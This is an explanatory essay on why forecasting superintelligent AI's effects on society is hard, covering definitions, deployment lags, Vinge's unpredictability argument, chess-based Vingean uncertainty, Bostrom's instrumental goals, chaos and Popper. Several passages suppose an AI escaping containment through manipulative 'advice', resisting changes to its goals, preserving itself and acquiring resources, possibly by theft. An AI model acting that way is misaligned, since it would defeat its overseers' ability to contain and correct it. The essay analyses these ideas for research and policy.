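# Forecasting what superintelligent AI would do to society: why it is hard, and the research agendas that try to make it tractable

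## What a forecast of superintelligence and its effects would have to state

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that would be far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually all domains. People have long asked how such systems would affect economies, governments and ordinary lives; the mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about intelligent machines and society in 1950. A usable forecast has to state which kind of system it concerns, which consequence, by what date, and how anyone would tell whether it had come true. Forecasters often leave one of these out, and then whether two people agree with a forecast may not show whether they expect the same outcome.

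The question is now practical, because a government that plans schools, pensions or power stations ten years ahead is already assuming some answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since revised, that many of the largest AI organisations treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade. They estimate that "effective compute", the computation available to developers when better algorithms are counted as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computation per dollar, 2.5 times more spending, and algorithms about three times as efficient. They round the result down from 11.25 and warn that the errors in the three factors compound. Among recent feats they list the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in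 under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, for which they cite OpenAI. They also allow that progress may soon level off, or that the effects may be no larger than the internet's.

### Human level and beyond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Existing models already surpass people at many of these tasks but lack breadth, so the first AGI would probably surpass people at many of them too.

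*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms. One requires a system that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A much stricter one requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another divides cognition into ten domains and adapts psychological tests to each; on this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. According to the report, participants' recommendations in policy exercises in 2024 varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

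The standard starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It defines superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from science to social skills and wisdom in general. The intellect can be made of anything. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

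Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against the organisations that Bostrom excluded. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must also be at least ten times faster, finishing in a year at most what would take an entire research field a decade. It must do this across virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, however far it surpasses human players.

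A system could meet Bostrom's definition and fall well short of DeepMind's. A single machine that reasoned better than the best mathematician, diplomat and engineer, but worked alone and at human speed, would give society one extraordinary adviser. A system that met DeepMind's definition would be more like thousands of new research institutes, and anyone forecasting its effects on medicine or war should expect something quite different. The gap between the two might be small in practice, because software can be copied perfectly and Genewein and colleagues allow millions of instances working in parallel to count as one superintelligence. Its size depends on how much hardware is available and how well the copies coordinate, which neither definition specifies.

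Neither definition sets an exact threshold, either. DeepMind's group is guided by the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, so the group sees no need for an exact threshold, only for a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. That is reasonable for a paper about technical routes from one to the other, but a dated forecast needs a point at which superintelligence counts as having arrived.

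### A yardstick that moves

DeepMind's definition limits the human experts to the tools of 2010 and ten years of work. Without a fixed year, "better than human experts" would become a higher standard over time, because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. Without either limit, no AI could meet the standard, because a group of humans with enough time could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task.

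Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, on which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it because the threshold would be higher, perhaps much higher if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI, and because the label "human obsolescence" would be misleading. The system would still need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

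Some critics think the comparison with humans cannot be fixed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning even at a single moment, because people differ in education and access to tools, and because there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a poor reference point for machines because it is itself a bundle of specialised abilities shaped by evolution. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition based on human performance doesn't specify the tests, the rule for combining scores or the pass mark, so anyone claiming that a system meets the definition has to supply these and may well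 choose ones that favour the claim.

These objections seem right about AGI as a scientific concept, but they have less force against forecasts of social effects. A hospital or an army choosing between a machine and a person compares the machine with people it could actually hire, working with the tools they have, and these choices change an economy. So the comparison with humans is worth keeping, provided the forecaster specifies which humans, with which tools, on which tasks, before the results are in.

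### Transformative AI and societal impact

A forecast can also avoid this problem by defining the technology by its consequences. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced it partly because a system could have such effects while lacking many human abilities. For example, an AI that only designed and interpreted experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

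People tend to underestimate the size of the change Muehlhauser meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, he complained that the term reminded most readers of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and on those measures the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

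Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could satisfy in any of several ways. One is the ability to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined its threshold in similar terms, as AI that transforms society by replacing humans for at least 50 per cent of economically useful work. But the survey's threshold requires AI to have already replaced people, whereas a machine in a laboratory might meet Karnofsky's condition before anyone had lost a job. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the survey's threshold gives only a lower bound on significant change, and that it is unclear what exactly counts as economically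 useful work.

A societal impact is a change in how people live, work, govern or hold power, as distinct from what an AI system can do in a test. Falling wages would be one, and so would a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which capability tests would not measure.

### Capability, deployment, social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast may target. In the first, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products and workflows include it. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Surveys show a related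 gap, with AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour 69 years apart.

Medical diagnosis shows how far apart the stages can be. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that simulates a panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper by Microsoft researchers, describes the method. The doctor or the system starts with a short summary of a difficult case and must request each further detail from a second AI model, which reveals a finding only when explicitly asked. The scoring covers both the diagnosis and the cost of the tests ordered. According to the news report *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), the system was right on 83.2 per cent of 304 published cases, compared with 36.1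 per cent for generalist doctors, and on 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the system can diagnose from prepared case files, but no evidence of how it would perform with frightened patients who describe their symptoms badly. Microsoft doesn't expect major deployments until 2027.

An older system gives some idea of how long the later stages can take. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without a physician's review, who needs a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any branch of medicine. In trials with 900 patients, it caught 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. The capability therefore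 existed in 2018, and the manufacturer reports that the system has been deployed in more than 1,000 clinics. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients in the United States had an AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, although clinics had a billing code for it from 2021.

The hope is that AI screening for diabetic eye disease will lead more people to have the yearly eye examination, and so fewer to go blind. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a figure from before AI screening, when 50 to 60 per cent of diabetic patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, had the examination each year. More recently, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that more than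 half of patients miss it, even in rich countries, and that the disease is still the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. The two figures cover different populations, so they cannot show that nothing has improved, but they make a large improvement unlikely. The main obstacles were access, cost, scheduling and, for some patients, anxiety about the test, rather than the algorithm.

The delay may be shorter for other AI systems than in this one slow case. Software can reach users almost immediately through the internet, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment. Some effects can also come before the third stage, since an AI system capable of cyberattacks can do damage before anyone sells it as a product.

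### Kinds of forecast, and a claim that can fail

A dated forecast gives a time by which something will happen, and a probabilistic forecast gives the probability that it will. Karnofsky did both in 2016 when he put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. No single outcome can refute a forecast like that. Even if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, he had allowed up to a 90 per cent chance of that. Testing this kind of forecast requires many forecasts from the same person, to see whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

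A conditional forecast is a forecast of one event on the assumption that another event or policy occurs. This is the most useful kind for policymakers. Knowing that a disaster has a 20 per cent chance does little to help a minister decide what to do. It would help her much more to know that the chance is 25 per cent without a given law and 10 per cent with it. The difference may not be the effect of the law, though, because governments that pass such a law may differ in other ways from those that do not.

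A qualitative forecast describes the character of a change without giving a number. For example, Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of transformations across science and technology, rather than the single jump many people imagine. Such a forecast can usefully redirect attention, but it is hard to prove wrong unless someone says in advance what would count against it.

The qualitative forecast "AI will transform work" is of little use because almost any future would satisfy it. A forecaster could instead predict whether the average employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 in the United States, as published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, will be below 65 per cent in 2035. This version specifies a date, a measure and a threshold, so people who disagree on other questions could still look up the answer in early 2036.

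The rewriting has drawbacks. A deep recession could push the rate below 65 per cent without AI, so the forecast needs a second question, perhaps about whether the losses fall mostly in occupations where AI can do the tasks. AI might also transform work without changing the employment rate, if people keep their jobs at half the pay or spend their days checking what machines produce, so the forecast also needs questions about wages and tasks. Sarma and colleagues observe that because forecasting platforms need criteria anyone can verify, their targets are narrower than the broad idea of AGI and easier to hit. The platforms' dates are therefore probably too early for AGI in the broad sense.

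A very large change could also alter what a measure means. An employment rate of 40 per cent means hardship in an economy where people live on wages. If most income came from public payments or from owning machines, the same rate might mean that people had stopped doing work they disliked, so a correct forecast of the rate would not tell anyone what life was like.

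## Whether the actions of a more intelligent agent can be predicted

Even a forecast that states a date, a measure and a threshold is a guess if nobody can foresee anything about what the system would do. The best-known argument that nobody can comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because they have to invent particular stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future".

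### Vinge's argument

Vinge argued mostly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster, and machines that ran such trials faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. Behind the analogy is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

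1. To predict what an agent will choose, a forecaster has to reason at least as well as the agent does.
2. People will not reason as well as a superintelligence.
3. The choices of superintelligences will shape the world once they exist.
4. Therefore people cannot predict what that world will be like.

Vinge left the premise about prediction implicit in 1993, but a summary of his view on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI, states it explicitly. He had met the problem earlier while writing fiction. In a passage reprinted in LessWrong's article on Vingean uncertainty, he recalls trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either.

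The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because they only rule out predicting the choices. To reach a conclusion about the world, Vinge must also assume that nobody can foresee where a series of choices will lead without foreseeing the choices themselves, and his own paper contains a counterexample. He argues that locking up a superhuman machine would fail, and asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner, given years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge predicts the escape without saying what the advice would be.

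The prisoner has what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running at high speed. People could in principle retrace such a mind's reasoning, but only after the fact. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. A dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years of dog life without arriving at a single human insight, and a dog could not retrace a proof however long it had. Vinge thought that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the Singularity, and his opaque wall depends on it.

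### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list in September 1998. Vinge, who was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, remarked that these critics objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

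Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate ideas: very fast progress (which he named "verticality"), the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. If superintelligence arrived very quickly but people had foreseen the consequences, it would be unclear whether a singularity had taken place. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that nobody can learn anything about the world afterward, however hard they try. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make things go well, since they couldn't tell which present actions would help.

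If nothing about the future after superintelligence could be predicted, nobody would have grounds for preferring one way of starting it to another. That consequence does not make the claim of complete unpredictability false, but it is hard to reconcile with Vinge's own view in 1993 that people could still set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

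Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would describe some of their behaviour. Neither prediction is easy to check, and the first holds only for agents that have a use for more matter.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. He expected predictions to become gradually less clear the further ahead people looked, as they usually do, rather than to become impossible at some sharp limit. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, believed that an open-minded person could understand anything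 a superintelligence did, given time and data.

Hanson and Sullivan may well be right about understanding, but Vinge's argument depends only on a failure of prediction, and people often understand things they could not have predicted. A club chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a winning move that she would never have found herself. So their replies weaken the comparison with goldfish but do not refute the argument.

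The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" could mean. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for certain who would win, but the evidence made a Clinton victory very likely, and Nielsen counted that as a useful degree of predictability. He thought people could manage something similar for a world dominated by AI, if only by ruling out what physics forbids. He was much less sure that anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which a forecast of societal impact requires, and he noted that forecasters already find this hard in today's society.

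Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was the contributor whose view was closest to Vinge's. He held that evolution, game theory and everyday physics underlie all ordinary assumptions about life, and that none of them would survive the Singularity, so nobody could apply those assumptions to the world after it. Yet he was certain that human civilisation would not survive either, which is itself a prediction about a world he thought people could not model.

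In the open discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) suggested that people might predict a few simple things about superhuman agents without understanding their thoughts, as insects do with people. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its rough model of them as large animals to avoid works for its purposes. Lice and cockroaches have done well living with humans. This is true within limits, but Finney's examples are mostly insects that prospered. A butterfly that avoids nets cannot anticipate that someone will plough up its meadow, and a government asking about superintelligence wants to know about changes of that kind.

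Vinge conceded part of the argument and restated his view as two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He had also come to find a milder picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition supplied by everything beneath it. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, added that his two claims left the form of the later world entirely open. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called the bet foolish.

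Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and moved the dispute to how soon and how fast the change would come. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. Yet Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, summarises a later talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that what follows it is unknowable. The claim Vinge defended against critics was the milder one, which is compatible with many successful forecasts.

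### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vingean uncertainty is uncertainty about the particular actions of an agent more capable than oneself, and it can coexist with confidence about the result. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to LessWrong, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, adds the qualification "without machine aid", which matters because a programmer could run a second copy of the machine to see its moves. But even without such help, the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win.

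The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on that confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With a gap of 400 points this comes to 1/1.1, or 0.91. With 800 points it comes to 1/1.01, or 0.99. A spectator who knows nothing except the two ratings can expect the stronger player to take about 99 points from 100 games, and may be unable to name one move in any of them.

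A spectator can know more about how a chess game will end than about the moves that will produce that result. LessWrong illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to these probabilities. On every turn she has the same expectations about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

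Her two sets of beliefs can differ because she cannot work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. Deep Blue's choice depends on consequences she hasn't seen, so if it surprises her with an apparent blunder, that suggests the move was better than she realised. The same move from RandomBlue is probably the blunder it looks like, because RandomBlue's choice doesn't depend on those consequences.

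Greater intelligence does not always make an agent harder to predict. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a person already knows the best play and can predict what any competent opponent will do, even a superintelligent one. A superintelligence's actions should therefore be hardest to predict in complex, open-ended domains, which include most social questions.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the lesson from chess to the world. Using the modern chess program Stockfish 17 as its example, it argues that as AIs become smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but their success in reaching their goals becomes easier to predict. This is a good answer to the view that superior intelligence rules out all prediction. As a forecasting method, however, it relies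 heavily on conditions that hold in chess. A spectator knows what both players want, one side's gain is the other's loss, the rules stay the same, and ratings summarize the results of many earlier games. There is no such record of contests between a superintelligence and a society, so nobody has a value of d to put into the formula.

### Three ways to predict an agent's goals

People may be able to predict the results of an agent's actions better than the actions themselves, but only if they know its goals. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that they cannot infer those goals from the agent's intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on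 Boracay. Bostrom denies that this makes such agents unpredictable, and gives three ways to learn about their goals.

A forecaster can predict a system's actions from its design if the builders succeed in giving it a stable goal. The system will pursue that goal, and the more intelligent it is, the more resourceful it will be. Someone who knows who will build the system and what they will want from it can therefore make a prediction before it exists. But the prediction depends on the builders' success, and Bostrom notes that his claim about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible does not imply that it is easy to give a machine the goal one wants. A company's intentions for its system are evidence of what the system will do only to the extent that the company's methods work.

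In 1998 Bostrom had made a much larger forecast on the same basis and called it the track hypothesis. He began with the values that many of the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. For each value, some arrangement of the world contains as much of it as possible. He suggested that the world would settle into one of these arrangements, as if onto a track, so forecasters would need to consider only a fairly small number of possible futures. He conceded that even someone who knew which value would win might not be able to calculate what arrangement would maximise it, or imagine what living in that world would be like. For example, nobody could now say what the universe would have to look like to maximise pleasure.

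The hypothesis holds only if the builders make no serious mistake, one value wins outright, and whoever holds that value wants as much of it as possible. The last condition is doubtful for most people, who want enough money, enough safety and some say in how they live, and would accept a compromise with their neighbours. A world run by such compromises might never settle on a fixed course. The hypothesis also concerns only the final outcome. It doesn't help predict wages or elections in the first twenty years, which may matter more to a forecaster.

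Bostrom's second source of evidence is inheritance. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy might keep the person's motives, even after it was enhanced to superintelligence. He advises caution because copying or enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. The argument also applies only to minds with a human template. An AI system trained on human writing has learned a great deal about people's motives, but it is not a copy of anyone, so Bostrom's argument does not show that it shares them.

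The remaining method works even when the agent's final goal is unknown, because some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom expects a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue them. Most agents with plans for the future have a reason to keep existing, to stop others from altering their final goals, to improve their own abilities and to acquire resources, even if they lack human drives such as fear. Most people, Bostrom remarks, have no drive to file a tax return. Someone who knew nothing else about them could still predict that they would probably file one, because not filing causes trouble for nearly any plan. Such predictions get better as the agent gets more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

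The reasoning also works in reverse, from a machine to the intelligence of its designers. An example on LessWrong is a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Metal pipes would suggest that something had to keep its shape, and superconducting cables that electricity had to be moved efficiently. An engineer could infer that the designers were very capable and still not know what they wanted the machine for.

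### Unknown goals and several players

Suppose an observer does not know whether the stronger chess player wants to win, to lose, or to prolong the game as long as possible. The Elo formula no longer predicts the result. The observer can still predict that the player will avoid being checkmated early if it wants to win or to prolong the game, but not if it wants to lose. A forecaster who relies on Bostrom's intermediate goals is in roughly the same position. These are things an agent needs on the way to many final goals, though not all.

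A forecaster might conclude that an AI system with long-term aims would seek money, energy and computing power, which is a good reason to worry about conflict with people who need the same things. But the forecaster could not tell from this whether the system would earn its resources, lobby for them or steal them. That depends on which method works best in circumstances the system understands better than the forecaster does, so the choice is uncertain in the same way as a stronger chess player's moves. The conclusion also depends on how far ahead the system's goals extend, since a system that cared only about finishing this afternoon's task would have little reason to care whether it existed next year.

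Rivals also make the forecast weaker. When two players have equal ratings, d is zero and the expected score is 0.5, so knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help a spectator predict who will win. The same would be true of two equally capable AI systems with opposed aims, however far both surpassed humans. Someone could still predict that an AI would win rather than a person, which may be the most important fact, but what the world was like afterward would depend on which AI won.

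Outside chess, rivals can also make deals. Bostrom points out that an agent might deliberately change its final goals to be trustworthy. If potential partners could inspect its goals, it could adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let them verify this. Agents might also change their goals because other agents had preferences about those goals, or drop parts that took more resources to store than they were ever likely to be worth. So even someone who knew every system's original goals might be wrong about what those systems wanted after they had dealt with each other.

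Competition can also produce results that nobody intended. In his 1998 replies, Vinge describes two states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, both convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. Each spies on the other, the race speeds up, and in the last hours both take enormous risks. He thought this might end in extinction. If it did, a forecaster who had relied on what either side wanted would have been wrong. Each side's fear of coming second made disaster likely, and a human observer could see this without being able to follow either laboratory's work.

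This suggests that the structure of a competition is sometimes easier to predict than the competitors. An economist who cannot guess any one firm's strategy may still expect prices to fall when many firms sell the same product. Bostrom hoped the same might be true of competition among superintelligences. But the economist's forecast depends on conditions such as enforceable contracts and the absence of a cartel. Unlike chess players, who cannot change the rules of their game, capable agents may be able to change these conditions.

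### Chaos as a limit on prediction and control

An agent that always got what it wanted would be predictable in that respect, but chaos is one reason to think that no agent could. A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that after a while nobody can predict what it will do. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks.

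Greater intelligence would help little in predicting the ball's path. Measuring its position a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces to the prediction, since 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125. In practice, nobody can measure the position more finely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict more than 12 bounces. Heninger and Johnson conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems generally. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

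Chaotic systems often have predictable statistics even when their details are unpredictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but the average rainfall for a spring month is fairly predictable. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. In some systems, however, the statistics shift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started, so the averages are no more predictable than the details.

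Heninger and Johnson also show that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they call the question partly unsolved. If they are right, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. One reader of their essay replied that people manipulate each other all the time without such precision. That seems right about persuasion in general, since a swindler doesn't need to predict everything his victim will do.

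Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain could make a detailed digital copy of it far harder to build, perhaps impossible on a classical computer, which would also affect Bostrom's method of inheritance. But a copy would not have to match its original moment by moment to share its motives, just as people stay recognisably themselves even though nobody can predict their next thought.

People may still be able to control what they can't fully predict. Another reader observed that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can act on it and avoids the most chaotic parts of the table. People forecast the weather, but they also build roofs to protect themselves from it. Someone with a trustworthy superintelligence to consult could ask it for plans that don't require predicting unpredictable events.

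Sensitivity to small causes can even help an agent that keeps measuring and correcting, because it can steer a chaotic system with very slight pushes. If it loses contact, the system soon stops doing what the agent wanted. One commenter suggested that opponents with faster feedback could cancel out the pushes, or base their decisions on random numbers that the superintelligence could neither predict nor influence.

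Confidence that a superintelligence will reach its goal should depend on the kind of goal. If it wanted to keep a city's electricity on for twenty years, it could respond to storms and breakdowns as they happened, and a forecaster could be confident it would succeed without knowing how it would handle any of them. If it wanted to decide an election twenty years away with a single act today, and could do nothing afterwards, its intelligence would help it much less.

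## Discoveries and outcomes that nobody has yet thought of

A forecaster who knew exactly what a superintelligence wanted would still not know what it was going to discover. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that ignorance of this kind rules out forecasting the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the next stage from them, such as Marx's sequence from feudalism through capitalism to socialism. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from Popper's preface. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

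1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus relied on the best knowledge of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

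Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He accepted that economists and others can predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough gives the example of an economist predicting that a tax cut will bring growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next year. Few discoveries will upset that forecast within a year, but many could upset a forecast for the next fifty years.

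AI that speeds up research would reduce how far ahead such forecasts are reliable. If every field moved ten times faster, which is the minimum speed-up in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, a ten-year forecast would have to allow for as much new knowledge as a hundred-year forecast does now. Someone writing in 1926 about the world of 2026 would have known nothing of penicillin, nuclear fission or the structure of DNA.

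The acceleration may be much smaller than that. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the research that AI contributes and the rising effort that many fields need just to keep up their rate of progress. Small differences between the two growth rates matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose research effort grows by 30 per cent a year. If the effort needed for a constant rate of discovery grows by 25 per cent a year, discoveries will come about 48 per cent faster after ten years. If it grows by 35 per cent, they will come about 31 per cent more slowly. Nobody can yet measure either rate well enough to tell these cases apart.

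### What people can know about a discovery before making it

Popper defended his premise about knowledge by arguing that describing a future discovery in advance is contradictory, because anyone who could describe it would already have made it. For example, anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have had the knowledge that was supposed to come later.

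People can't know the content of a discovery in advance, but they can know other things about it. A company halfway through a drug trial may know that by December it will learn whether the drug works, and it can prepare for both answers.

People can also predict how fast a field will advance without predicting any particular advance. The yearly growth in computation per dollar that Genewein and colleagues use in their estimate has lasted six decades and amounts to a nearly 58-fold increase every ten years. An engineer in 1980 could have extended that trend without knowing how to design any of the chips of 1990. The method is less reliable when nobody knows what level the trend has to reach. Prediger (2017), in *On the Importance of Monitoring and Directing Progress in AI*, argues that nobody can date the breakthroughs AI requires without knowing what they are, but that projecting past trends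 may still give a fair idea of future capability. He adds that Ray Kurzweil, who made dated forecasts this way, had already missed some of his milestones.

Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee all its own discoveries, so asking one for a forecast would not remove the difficulty. His claim concerns only self-prediction. A chemistry teacher can predict what her pupils will find in the laboratory because she already knows it, but people trying to forecast a superintelligence's discoveries don't have that knowledge.

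### Lower and upper limits

Sometimes people can show that a technology is possible long before they can build it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for proposing machines that would assemble products atom by atom, called this exploratory engineering. It involves designing a machine using only well-established physics and leaving wide margins wherever the calculations are uncertain. If the design is sound, later technology can do at least as much as the designed machine would.

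Spaceflight is a good example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with and without fuel. An orbit close to the Earth requires about 8 kilometres a second. Hydrogen burning in oxygen can produce an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so the rocket must be about six times as heavy with its fuel as without it. Gravity and air resistance make the real figure higher, but a rocket that is mostly fuel is not absurd. A careful reader could have concluded that spaceflight was possible half a century before the first satellite.

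The same reader would have learned nothing about the arms race that paid for the rockets, or about satellite navigation. The method also works only if the engineer has not overlooked a physical obstacle. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler had overlooked one, and that Drexler's molecular assemblers could not work as described.

Physics also sets upper limits. Genewein and colleagues list Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. This limit is far too high to be useful for forecasting wages in 2040.

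The time that experiments take is a more useful limit. If nobody can simulate a process precisely enough, researchers have to wait for it to happen, and Genewein and colleagues think this may be true of living organisms, economies and societies. If a study has to follow people for twenty years to see whether a drug prolongs life, using AI to design the drug faster doesn't shorten the study. Researchers might shorten it by using an early sign that predicts the result, but they would first have to establish that the sign is reliable.

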